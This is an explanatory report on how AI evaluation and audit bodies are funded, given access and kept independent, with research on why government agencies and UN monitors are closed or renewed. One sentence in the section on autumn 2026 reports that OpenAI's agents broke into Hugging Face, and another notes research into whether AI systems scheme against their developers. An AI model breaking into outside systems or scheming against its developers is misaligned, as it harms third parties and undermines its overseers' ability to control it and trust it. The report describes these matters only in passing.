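# Why AI evaluation and audit bodies persist or are wound down, and how funding independence shapes them

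## What AI evaluation and audit bodies are, and who creates and pays them

AI evaluation and audit bodies are outside organisations that test AI companies' systems or check what the companies say about their safety. Some are run by governments, others are non-profits funded by donations, and a growing number are businesses. Most are small and only a few years old. They concentrate on "frontier" AI, the most capable current general-purpose systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines these as systems no more than a year behind the best. Whether such a body lasts, and whether outsiders can trust what it publishes, probably depends largely on who created it, who pays it and who gives it access.

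### Evaluation and audit

Evaluation means testing an AI system to learn what it can do, what it tends to do and how well its safeguards work. Testers typically give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse the responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). For example, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian non-profit, published a report on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the report among its evaluations of "autonomous capabilities", roughly how much a model can get done on its own. An evaluation like this measures the model and does not assess whether OpenAI behaved well.

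Auditing means checking a company's claims, controls or conduct against a stated standard and reporting a conclusion. Suppose the developer of that model had promised, in a published safety policy, to test every new version for hacking skills before release. An auditor could check this without using the model, by asking for the test records, comparing their dates with the release date and interviewing the people who signed off, and would then report whether the company kept its promise.

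People in the field use these terms less neatly than this. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" broadly, for any measurement or analysis of a model or the organisation behind it, and "verification" for confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power a training run used. An audit in their sense draws on both and needs access to information that the company keeps private. Much current work falls in between. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, under an agreement of November 2026, Transluce, a non-profit research group, will review OpenAI's own alignment tests (tests of whether a model does what its developers intend) for gaps. Like an audit, this is a check on the company, but there is hardly any agreed standard to check against. A financial auditor can compare the books with accounting rules, while an AI auditor has mostly the developer's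 own policies and a small amount of new regulation.

Audits also differ in how far the auditor trusts what the company says. Brundage and colleagues propose four "assurance levels". At the lower levels, the auditor relies on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one particular system. At higher levels, the auditor verifies more claims directly and examines the whole organisation, and at the top level the auditor can rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues put the best practice of January 2026 at the lowest level, so AI audits today can catch carelessness far more easily than dishonesty. They judge the upper two levels out of reach for now, both technically and organisationally.

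A different weakness of evaluations is that AI systems may not behave the same way outside a test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to get results that reveal much beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford, thinks evaluations are getting less accurate as the systems grow more complex. Two honest teams could therefore interpret the same results differently, and a reader who cannot rerun the tests has to rely on what is known about the team.

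### Governments, non-profits and firms

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the British government's testing body. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and employs more than 100 technical staff. It tests leading models before and after release and advises policymakers on its findings. Its American counterpart is a much smaller division of the Commerce Department that was created during Joe Biden's presidency. It was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Brundage and colleagues credit both institutes with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

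METR is the best example of a non-profit that has tried to avoid funding from AI companies. It has accepted none, and foundations and individual donors pay for most of its work. However, it uses a large number of free "tokens", the units in which developers measure the use of their models.

Commercial assessors vary in size and origin. Accenture, a large consulting firm, is sending evaluators from its specialist AI business, Faculty, to work inside the AI company Anthropic. Vals AI, which benchmarks language models, is a much smaller firm. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems scheme against their developers, operated until recently as a non-profit under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that lends its legal status to a project. In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into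 its charter. It said demand for its research and evaluations was growing faster than a non-profit could serve. It has since taken money from venture investors and set up a separate arm to sell tools that monitor AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision). Philanthropy still supports its governance work and some of its research.

An inspected industry can also create its own inspector. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers after a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865. The association became the first TÜV, one of a family of German safety inspection bodies. An inspector that also insures a boiler loses money when it passes a bad one, and none of the AI bodies below carries a similar risk.

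| Body | Creator | Legal basis | Payer | Source of access to models | Power to compel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | UK government | Part of a government department | Taxpayers, £66m a year | Agreements with developers, often before release | None |
| CAISSI (US) | Biden administration | Division of the Commerce Department | Taxpayers, $10m a year | Voluntary cooperation of developers | None |
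| METR | Private researchers | Non-profit | Donors, including the UK institute; a small EU contract; free tokens from developers | Agreements with developers | None |
| Apollo Research | Private researchers | Public benefit corporation since 2026 | Investors, some philanthropy, a new product business | Agreements with developers | None |
| Accenture (Faculty) | Existing consulting business | Commercial company working with Anthropic by agreement | Anthropic directly, plus Accenture's own investment | Anthropic's invitation | None |

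As the last column shows, none of these bodies can order a developer to hand over a model, open its records or delay a release. Even the British and American governments test only with developers' consent, and OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes its dealings with their institutes as "testing partnerships". Compulsion is starting to appear through laws aimed at developers. Koivula and Tlaie note that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out situations in which a developer must obtain an independent assessment. In September 2026 California's governor signed one law on standards for "independent verification organizations" and another that creates a registry of evaluators, as Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports. He left the question of whether the state should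 also require developers to let evaluators work inside their offices to an expert group.

Anthropic says it will fund Accenture's in-house safety evaluation work directly for now but would prefer pooled or government money in the long run, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The two companies also have other business together. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude, Anthropic's model (Anthropic, 2025). AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, came out on the same day as the evaluation deal. It calls for evaluators to have no "other significant commercial business" with the companies they assess, and Accenture does not seem to meet this condition. The letter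 also rules out rewards that depend on the findings, but that would still allow an ordinary flat fee from the company being inspected.

### Four things a body can lose

An AI evaluation or audit body needs legal existence, money, access to the systems it examines, and permission to publish. Different people often control these four things, and losing any one of them can stop the work.

Legal existence is the easiest to see from outside. It normally comes with a mandate, meaning the body's tasks and powers and the document that grants them. Ministers set the British institute's mandate. METR wrote its own mission, but when it works inside a company, its tasks there depend on what the company will agree to. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment there would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent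 at all*, 2026).

Koivula and Tlaie worried most about money. In July 2025, they called the funding of independent assessors "brittle and unsustainable", because many assessors are so small that they could come to depend on regular contracts from a single AI company. Individual staff can also depend on AI companies. Those recruited from one may still hold shares in it that they cannot yet sell, and some may hope to work later for a company they are now examining.

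Even a well-funded evaluation body may have access only to a company's public products. OpenAI has given outside evaluators access to early checkpoints (saved versions of an unfinished model) since GPT-4, but a company can grant access to one model and refuse it for the next. According to Brundage and colleagues, such access usually depends on one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public. They also expect testing public products to reveal less over time, partly because developers may use some of their riskiest systems only in-house.

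Permission to publish is the last of the four. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time for the company to fix findings before they become public (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay is reasonable when the finding is a security hole that criminals could use, but it also gives the company some say over when the public hears. ITPro reports that Goodfire, another of OpenAI's assessors, will publish what it discovers, but that the "primary audience" for its work is OpenAI's own researchers. An assessor that lost the right to publish could remain useful to the developer for years without anyone else learning what it found.

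A body can keep all four and still achieve little. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that outside assessments "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions about what to build and release.

The four can fail separately, so "closed" can mean either termination or de facto closure. Termination is the formal end of a body, through abolition, an expired mandate or a merger that stops its functions. De facto closure means that a body still exists in law but has lost the money, leadership, access or permission to publish that its work needs. Counting only terminations could include bodies whose work continues elsewhere and would miss those that have closed de facto. Apollo's old non-profit entity may eventually wind down, though Apollo Research had not settled its future in January 2026, but the research continues at the new company.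 CAISSI has a legal home and a budget, but by November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News. It is at least partway to de facto closure, though it may well still be testing models out of public view.

### Independence, and from whom

A body has formal independence when law, charter or contract protects it from interference. De facto independence is how freely it decides and publishes in practice. Apollo Research built some formal protection into its new company by reserving the third and sixth board seats for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The board had only three seats at the time, so Daniel Kokotajlo was the sole mission director, able to raise concerns but not to win a vote alone. METR has a published conflict-of-interest policy and declines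 donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Neither arrangement determines how an assessor will act when it has drafted an unflattering report about a company and wants early access to that company's next model.

Government bodies can also be less independent in practice than their formal status suggests. ABC News describes CAISSI as an independent division of the Commerce Department, but in the same report two anonymous former officials say its officials have been asked to report informally to a White House office.

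A body can be largely independent from politicians but not from industry, or the reverse. It is independent from politicians if ministers, officials and legislators cannot dictate its findings or punish it for them, and from industry if the inspected companies and their investors cannot do so. The AI Security Institute is publicly funded, so it does not depend on client fees, but it counts "Backing from No. 10", the prime minister's office, among its resources, and its chief technology officer is also the prime minister's AI adviser. She previously led the governance team at OpenAI, whose models the institute tests. These ties put the institute close to both government and industry, though they do not show that anyone has distorted a finding.

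METR does not report to a minister and lists no companies among its donors. It still relies on developers for access, and some of its money comes from the British institute and the EU's AI Office. The Straits Times reports that critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

Companies can also influence an evaluation body through the officials who control it. Some critics of CAISSI's new reporting line told ABC News that they feared officials would alter or mute its findings in deference to the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to the president might bring the centre prominence and perhaps more funding, which could happen even if the critics are right.

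### Autumn 2026

AI evaluation was a specialist concern until OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to embed outside evaluators in his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised them "employee-like access". Six large technology companies then signed a voluntary White House accord that included work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR. Nobody had settled who would choose or pay these assessors. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there were no standards for what such evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) found the same questions open in October. The companies made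 their own choices. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, each with a different assignment. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of them seemed free to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that there were no standards for embedded evaluation yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the four were credible picks and was glad OpenAI had acted without being forced to, but did not think the work met Altman's promise.

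## How often public bodies are closed, and which ones survive

AI evaluation bodies are too young to show how long such bodies usually last, but political scientists have been counting the closures of ordinary government agencies since the 1970s. Their estimates of an agency's chance of ending in a given year range from about one in 300 to about one in 14. Much of the gap comes from which agencies researchers included and what they counted as an ending.

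### Counting closures

Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, traced 175 organisations that existed inside US government departments in 1923. He found that 148 still existed in 1973 and 27 (about 15%) had ended.

Converting this result to a hazard rate, the chance that a body still alive at the start of a period ends during it, allows comparison with other studies. If the hazard rate is a constant h per year, the share of bodies still alive after t years is e^(−ht), so h = −ln(share alive) ÷ t. For Kaufman's organisations, this is −ln(148/175) ÷ 50, or about 0.34% a year. Dividing 15% by 50 gives a slightly lower figure because it ignores the falling number of organisations left to end. At 0.34% a year, about half of a group of agencies would still exist after 200 years.

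Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, followed 426 US agencies founded between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 had ended by the close of 1997. He gives this as 62%, but 251 is 59% of 426, the figure given in The Wilson Quarterly's summary of his article, *Bureaucratic Deaths*. An agency founded in 1950 had 47 years in which to end, but one founded in 1995 had only two, so neither percentage is an annual rate. Dividing the 251 endings by the agencies' combined 6,550 years of existence gives about 3.8% a year, more than 11 times Kaufman's rate.

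Lewis thinks Kaufman's method made agencies look more durable than they were. Kaufman compared two dates, so a bureau that opened in 1935 and closed in 1945 appears nowhere in his data. Many organisations on his 1923 list had already survived their early years. He also looked only at executive departments, where earlier research suggested agencies might last longer than independent ones. Lewis's sample, by contrast, contains no agency from before 1946. Lewis accepts that agencies from before 1933 may have been more durable, because more of them had a statutory basis. Both rates could therefore be roughly right, Kaufman's for established organisations and Lewis's for new ones.

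Lewis counted an agency as terminated if the government eliminated it with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. He did not count a new name alone or the move of a whole agency into a larger one. In 1995 Congress eliminated the Bureau of Mines, its staff and most of its work. Congress also ended the National Biological Service as a separate agency, but most of its staff and functions moved to the US Geological Survey. Both were terminations under Lewis's definition, although people who used the biological research may have noticed little change.

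Greasley and Hanretty (2016), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, used a broader definition of termination that included mergers, splits and replacements. They studied 723 British "arm's-length" bodies, which carry out public functions at some distance from ministers, between 1985 and 2008, and counted 420 terminations in 5,713 agency-years, or about 7.4% a year. When Ofcom, the communications regulator, replaced the Independent Television Commission under a 2003 law, the commission counted as terminated even though Ofcom took over its work. Greasley and Hanretty justify this by arguing that a reputation for independence belongs to a particular named organisation. Broadcasters could not assume that Ofcom would behave as the commission had. The same reasoning applies to AI evaluators, whose results readers often have to take on trust.

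| Study | Bodies | Endings | Hazard rate per year | Share alive after 10 years at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kaufman | 175 US organisations alive in 1923 | 27 by 1973 | 0.34% | 97% |
| Lewis | 426 US agencies founded 1946–1997 | 251 by 1997 | 3.8% | 68% |
| Greasley and Hanretty | 723 British arm's-length bodies, 1985–2008 | 420 | 7.4% | 48% |

Part of the difference between the American and British rates is probably due to which bodies were counted, rather than to differences between the two countries. Nearly half of the British agency-years belong to advisory bodies, which tend to be small and easy to abolish. Lewis left these out of the American data, along with research institutions and offices too small to appear in the official directory of the US government.

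These exclusions make it hard to apply his rate to AI bodies. The US testing centre does research and is a small division of a large department, so it might not have made his list. If it had, its recent name change would not count as an ending under his rules. Greasley and Hanretty mention renaming as one way to erase people's beliefs about an organisation, so the change might count as an ending on their reasoning.

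These counts all exclude METR and Apollo Research, because no minister or legislature can abolish them. Glor (2013) reviewed 33 studies of how often organisations end in the public, private and non-profit sectors. The US federal government had the highest average rate, followed by private firms, which she had expected to rank first. This is weak evidence, because business researchers and political scientists may define the end of an organisation differently, but it gives little reason to assume that a government AI institute will outlast a private one.

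### Legal form and purpose

Lewis found that agencies based on statute were about half as likely to end in a given year as those based on executive action. A new executive order can close an agency that an earlier order created, but closing a statutory agency normally takes a vote in Congress. Lewis adds that statutory agencies can more easily build support on the congressional committees that oversee and fund them. Kaufman had found no difference between the two types, but Lewis had data on many more endings and could control for party politics, war and whether an agency was meant to be temporary.

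This finding supports the case for the bills in Congress that would put the US testing centre into statute, but it probably overstates what a statute does by itself. An agency popular enough to get its own law might have lasted longer even without one. A statute also does not guarantee money. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on science and technology, then closed it in 1995 by ending its funding, without repealing the act that set it up.

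A statute can also insulate an agency from the president, for example by giving its leaders fixed terms or placing it outside the cabinet departments. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) summarises Lewis's other work as showing that some insulated agencies, though not necessarily all, last longer than agencies without this protection. Politicians often insulate an agency so that their successors cannot easily change its policies. Lewis points out that this achieves little if the successors can abolish the agency.

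In Britain, Greasley and Hanretty found that a public body's risk of being closed depended on its structure and purpose. Executive bodies and non-ministerial departments, which are usually more substantial organisations, had 54% of the risk that advisory bodies had. Regulators had about half the risk of bodies that represented groups such as consumers, probably because investors want to know that the rules will stay the same and a government that abolishes a regulator loses some of their confidence.

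Bodies that mainly provided expertise had about three-quarters of the representative bodies' risk of being closed, but the margin of error includes no difference. An AI testing institute provides expertise and cannot set rules, so it belongs in this less protected group. The categories are also somewhat subjective. Greasley and Hanretty sorted the bodies separately, agreed on 76% of them, and settled the rest by discussion.

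A body can survive and still lose important work. Britain's Food Standards Agency, a non-ministerial department, opened in 2000 after a decade of food scares damaged trust in the old system. It soon showed some independence by declining to back ministers' claims about the health benefits of organic food. After the 2010 election the new government reportedly considered abolishing it. The agency survived, as Greasley and Hanretty define survival, but ministers took back food labelling, where the agency had argued against the interests of retailers, and checking that food matches its label. When horse meat later turned up in ready meals sold as beef, the National Audit Office linked the scandal to these changes.

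Advisory bodies did much worse in the same period. According to the Institute for Government, a British think tank cited in Civil Service World's *'Disruptive and damaging to morale'*, their number fell from 500 in 2010 to just over 100 about twelve years later. The institute also named the Audit Commission, which regulated public sector organisations, among the bodies that ministers had scrapped without properly appreciating what they did. Its closure suggests that an audit role does little to protect a body when the responsible minister sees no need for it.

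### Changes of government

Lewis's main finding was that American agencies are most at risk when their political opponents take power. An agency's hazard rate, or its risk of being terminated at a given time, was about 67% higher when the president was from a different party than the president who was in office when it was founded. The rate also roughly doubled when one party held both the White House and Congress. An agency that was founded when one party controlled both, and later faced the other party in control of both, was about 20% less likely to survive ten years. The US testing centre was founded under Biden and is now overseen by the Trump administration, so it has had an "unfriendly president" since January 2025 by Lewis's definition, which is based only on party.

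Some of the agencies in Lewis's account had made enemies through their findings. The Bureau of Agricultural Economics produced cotton price forecasts that some members of Congress disliked, and the racial overtones of one of its community surveys in Mississippi angered Southern conservatives. The conservative Farm Bureau Federation had also consistently opposed it. Under President Eisenhower, the agriculture secretary closed the bureau and gave its functions to two other agencies. Lewis gives no indication that the forecasts were wrong. A body whose job is measurement can lose political support through accurate work, and this risk is probably greater for an AI evaluator than for an agency that pays out grants.

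Support from outside government can help a public body survive. *Policy Networks and the US Congressional Efforts to Terminate Four* (2012) compares four agencies that Congress tried to eliminate. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment and two economic regulators, but the National Endowment for the Arts survived, which the study attributes partly to an active network of supporters. Four cases cannot establish a general rule, but the explanation is plausible. Arts organisations across the country had a direct interest in the endowment, while the technology office worked mainly for the legislators who were deciding whether to close it.

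British studies disagree about whether a change of government makes agencies more likely to be closed. Greasley and Hanretty expected a strong effect, since a British government with a majority faces fewer obstacles than an American president. They used the text of budget speeches to place the current and founding governments on a left-right scale, and found that the distance between them had almost no effect on closure. However, James, Petrovsky and colleagues found in *The Politics of Agency Death* that ministers tend to close agencies that earlier ministers created, and that heavy media attention strengthens this tendency.

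Both results could be correct. James and colleagues studied executive agencies, which deliver services close to ministers and which Greasley and Hanretty deliberately excluded. They also looked at changes of minister and prime minister, not only changes of government. A minister who wants to make a mark may close a predecessor's agency even when both belong to the same party. The AI Security Institute is not an executive agency, but it sits inside a government department, so the findings of James and colleagues are probably the better guide to its risks. The institute survived the change from a Conservative to a Labour government in 2024, and the new government later changed "Safety" in its name to "Security".

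Another explanation Greasley and Hanretty offer for their result is that arm's-length bodies may adjust to a new government just enough to make closing them unnecessary. If so, long survival could be a sign of compliance, and we cannot tell from survival statistics alone whether a body resisted pressure or gave in early.

Good performance does not seem to protect public bodies much from closure. James and colleagues found that British agencies that missed their targets were no more likely to close than others, and that replacement agencies did no better than the ones they replaced. The targets may have been a poor measure of how well the agencies worked, but ministers had them and apparently did not use them to decide what to close. Agencies that depended less on government appropriations were somewhat less likely to close.

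### Age

The economist Anthony Downs argued in the 1960s that government bureaus become less likely to die as they age, because they have had longer to win allies. Theories of deliberate agency design instead predict that an agency is safest at the start, when the politicians who founded it are still around to protect it, and that the danger grows as they leave.

Carpenter and Lewis proposed a different pattern, based on how politicians learn. A politician who creates an agency does not know how good it will be, and learns this from rare, costly events, such as a scandal or an obvious failure. In their model, the politician keeps a running score, S(t) = z₀ + Z(t) − λt, where z₀ is a starting value, Z(t) is the total loss from such events up to time t, and λ is the rate of loss from an average agency. The score rises when an agency does worse than average.

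In the model, the politician closes the agency the first time its score crosses a threshold. The threshold is higher than the cost of closing the agency, because closure is practically irreversible and waiting brings more information. The hazard rate should therefore start at zero, when no losses have built up, rise as bad agencies become apparent, and then fall once most of the remaining agencies are good. Some agencies never reach the threshold.

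Carpenter and Lewis tested this on a revised version of Lewis's data, with temporary agencies removed, which left 398 agencies and 227 endings. The hazard rate rose to a peak at about five years and then declined unevenly. It started above zero, which the model does not predict. Another bump at 28 years may only reflect how few agencies were left by then. Neither of the older theories fits this shape. They controlled for changes of party, which could also produce a delayed peak, but had no data to rule out another explanation, that agencies get more expensive to run in their first years.

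The British and American AI institutes both date from late 2023, so they are approaching the age at which American agencies have been most at risk. This is an average across very different agencies, so it does not predict what will happen to either institute. The model counts a loss to a politician both when an agency fails at its job and when it does something the politician did not want. A safety evaluator that publishes an accurate but embarrassing result could cause the second kind of loss. Nobody has shown that this happens often, and Carpenter and Lewis did not test whether closures follow soon after visible failures. The finding that missed targets made no difference in Britain is weak evidence against a link between failure and closure, although a missed target rarely attracts as much attention as a scandal.

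The model predicts that politicians will close fewer agencies when deficits are high, because closing one brings short-term expenses such as severance pay, relocation and favours to its supporters. Carpenter and Lewis found this pattern in the American data, although politicians nearly always justify closures as a way to save money. In Britain, Greasley and Hanretty found that higher government debt raised the risk of closure for bodies in their third to seventh years and lowered it for younger and older ones. A tight budget is therefore not a reliable sign of coming closures, though it may still lead to cuts that leave a body open but unable to do much.

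### International organisations

International organisations end fairly often too. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020), in *Death of International Organizations*, traced intergovernmental bodies back to 1815 and found that more than a third had ended. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, found that many of the organisations that still existed had little real activity. An AI body that had closed de facto would be much like these "zombies", which a count of formal endings would record as survivors.

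Debre and Dijkstra (2021), in *Institutional Design for a Post-Liberal Order*, found that international organisations with larger permanent staffs were more likely to survive. A large staff can look for new work when the old work runs out, and can lobby member governments. Size mattered less in the American data, where Lewis found no clear effect of an agency's budget after accounting for other factors. This may be because closing an international organisation usually requires several governments to agree, while a single government can close its own agency.

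### AI bodies that have ended

A few AI oversight and advisory bodies have already ended, or have at least lost the people who made them work.

| Body | Started | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council | March 2019 | Google cancelled it in April 2019, after staff protested against one of its members |
| Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (UK) | 2018 | Its advisory board ended in 2023, and the government renamed the centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in February 2024 |
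| AI Safety and Security Board, US Department of Homeland Security | April 2024 | The department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees in January 2025 |

Google's council is the clearest case of closure, since it lasted little more than a week. The British centre's staff carried on under the new name, so Lewis would probably not count it as terminated, while Greasley and Hanretty might. The American board lost its members, so it closed in practice, whatever its formal status. All three mainly gave advice, and none tested frontier models as METR or the AI Security Institute does.

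A closure rate calculated from this list would be unreliable, because the calculation requires the total number of years that all such bodies have existed, and there is no agreed list of those bodies. Closures that made the news are also easier to find than small groups that quietly stopped meeting. Even a perfect list would leave a lot of uncertainty. If it covered 100 body-years and these were the only three endings, the best estimate would be 3% a year, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6% to 8.8%. That range includes both Lewis's American rate and the British one, so three endings could not show whether AI bodies are unusually likely to close.

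## How renewal rules and vetoes decide the life of United Nations monitors

Closing an international body usually takes the agreement of several governments, and so does renewing one. If governments cannot agree, a monitor with an open-ended mandate continues, but one whose mandate has an expiry date closes when it expires.

The Security Council decides whether most United Nations monitors continue. A resolution needs votes in favour from nine of the Council's 15 members. Any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto a resolution by voting against it (UN News, 2017). This applies to resolutions to close a monitor as well as those to renew it.

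### The arithmetic of the default

Suppose a monitor needs renewing every year, and each permanent member has a 5% chance of blocking each renewal. If the five decide independently, renewal passes with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%, which leaves a 23% chance that the monitor ends. Its expected life is therefore 1 ÷ 0.226, or about 4.4 years. Only about 8% of such monitors would get through ten renewals.

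If the mandate is instead open-ended, and each permanent member has a 30% chance of wanting to close the monitor in any year, closure requires all five to agree, which has a probability of 0.3⁵, or about 0.24% a year. The monitor's expected life is then more than 400 years. Although the governments are much more hostile than in the first case, the monitor is expected to last over 90 times as long. Its annual risk of closure is slightly lower than the 0.34% that Kaufman found for established American agencies.

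These probabilities are invented, and they don't fit together very well. A government that wants a monitor gone would often refuse to renew it too, although the diplomatic damage from a public veto might deter some governments. If the 30% also applied to renewals, renewal would pass only 17% of the time.

The assumption that the five permanent members vote independently is a bigger problem. Russia and China often vote the same way, as do Britain, France and the United States, and all five react to the same events. In the table, the probabilities stay at 5% and 30%, but how closely the five are aligned varies.

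| How the five decide | Renewal passes | Expected life with annual renewal | Closure agreed, per year | Expected life if open-ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independently | 77% | 4.4 years | 0.24% | 412 years |
| As two independent blocs | 90% | 10 years | 9% | 11 years |
| All alike | 95% | 20 years | 30% | 3.3 years |

An open-ended mandate therefore protects a monitor only to the extent that the veto holders disagree about closing it. With two blocs, most of its advantage disappears in this example, partly because the example's governments are much more likely to want closure than to block renewal. If each bloc had only a 5% chance of wanting closure in a given year, an open-ended monitor would still last about 400 years.

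Decisions in different years are not independent either. The UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea lasted about 14 years. It would have had only a 3% chance of lasting that long if each renewal had been as risky as in the example. The risk was probably very low for most of that time, then jumped when Russia's interests changed. A long record of routine renewals is therefore weak evidence that the next one is safe.

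### Missions with no end date

The UN's two oldest peacekeeping missions have open-ended mandates. The UN Truce Supervision Organization (UNTSO) started in 1948 to observe the truce in the first Arab-Israeli war, and it still has observers in the region. The UN Military Observer Group in India and Pakistan (UNMOGIP) has watched the ceasefire in Kashmir since January 1949.

The Kashmir observers first worked for a UN commission. After the commission ended, the Security Council decided in March 1951 that they should continue to supervise the ceasefire, and it set no end date. India and Pakistan fought again in 1971, and in 1972 they signed the Simla Agreement, which defined a new Line of Control. India concluded that the observers' mandate had lapsed, because it referred specifically to the 1949 ceasefire line. Pakistan disagreed. According to UNMOGIP's *Background*, the Secretary-General has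 maintained that only the Security Council can end the mission. The mission has therefore continued despite the disagreement.

India has kept up its objection for more than fifty years. The Hindu's *Time U.N. observers left Kashmir* (2013) reports that India's ambassador suggested winding up the mission that year, and that Pakistan's ambassador replied that the mandate was still fully valid. When Secretary-General António Guterres visited the mission's Islamabad office in October 2026, India's foreign ministry said again that the mission had "outlived its relevance" (ETV Bharat, *'Outlived Its Relevance' After Simla Agreement*, 2026).

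India's UN ambassador had already argued more broadly that June, in *Bridging the Implementation Gap* (Harish, 2026), that the Council's measures for settling disputes peacefully do not have "perpetual validity" and that its mandates should face the same efficiency review as those of the General Assembly. He did not mention the Kashmir observers by name, but the argument fits them well. It is reasonable whatever one thinks of India's position on Kashmir, because under an open-ended mandate nobody has a regular occasion to ask whether the work is still useful.

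The observers can do only part of their job. Pakistan still sends complaints about ceasefire violations, but India has lodged none since January 1972. India also limits what the observers do on its side of the line, though it still provides them with transport and security. The Secretary-General last reported to the Council on the mission in 1972. The Wire's *With Simla Agreement Set Aside* argues that India's minimal contact has left the mission little more than symbolic. Guterres disagrees and praised the staff's dedication during his visit. Either way, the mission has kept its legal existence for decades without the full cooperation of one of the two sides it monitors.

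Money helps explain why both missions survive. They draw on the UN's regular budget, which the General Assembly approves for the whole organisation, while most peacekeeping missions depend on a separate peacekeeping budget. The Assembly cut the peacekeeping budget by about 10% for 2026–27, to $5.1 billion, and a financial crisis had already forced the UN to send home a quarter of its uniformed peacekeepers, according to UA.News' *Pakistan urged the UN not to weaken peacekeeping missions over budget cuts*. The regular budget has also had shortages, but a government that wanted to cut the Kashmir observers' funding would have to single out one small item in it and persuade the other members to agree.

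### Monitors that ended by veto

In 2015 the Security Council voted unanimously, with Russian and American support, to create the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a team that would find out who was using chemical weapons in Syria. The UN ran it jointly with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty that bans them. Arms Control Association's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe* describes how Russia later demanded substantial reforms to the team and rejected its findings, which placed some of the blame on Russia's ally, the Syrian government.

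The mandate was due to expire on 17 November 2017. On 24 October, eleven of the 15 members voted to extend it for another year, but Russia vetoed the resolution after failing to get the meeting adjourned. On 16 November, a second American draft won eleven votes and Russia vetoed it, according to UN Press' *Security Council Fails to Adopt 2 Draft Resolutions on Extending Mandate*. A rival draft from Bolivia did not get the nine votes it needed. Japan then proposed a shorter extension to allow more discussion. Its ambassador said that, despite their differences, the members agreed that the investigation should continue (UN Press). Russia vetoed that draft too, and the mandate expired.

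The investigation would end on its expiry date unless it was renewed, so Russia did not need a vote to close it. Russia could not have won such a vote in 2015, 2016 or 2017, because the other permanent members would have stopped it. The expiry date also gave Russia a strong bargaining position, since the investigation's supporters needed a deal before then.

Supporters of the North Korea panel tried harder to make a deal. Panels of experts monitor how governments carry out and evade UN sanctions, and this one had eight members and dated from 2009, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*. In March 2024 the Security Council postponed the vote on its renewal by six days to allow more negotiation, though the talks apparently produced no new text (Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024)). Malta's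 ambassador, Frazier (2024), said in *Security Council adoption of the mandate renewal of the 1718 Committee* that the draft already contained "significant compromises", including a link between the renewal and a broader discussion of sanctions. Russia wanted more, including a yearly vote on the sanctions themselves, which would have exposed them to a veto each year, as the panel was. It vetoed the draft, China abstained and the other 13 members voted in favour.

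The sanctions had no expiry date, so they stayed in force without the panel. By then Russia had a direct interest in what the experts might report. Britain has since accused Russia of helping North Korea evade sanctions and of receiving North Korean ballistic missiles for its war in Ukraine.

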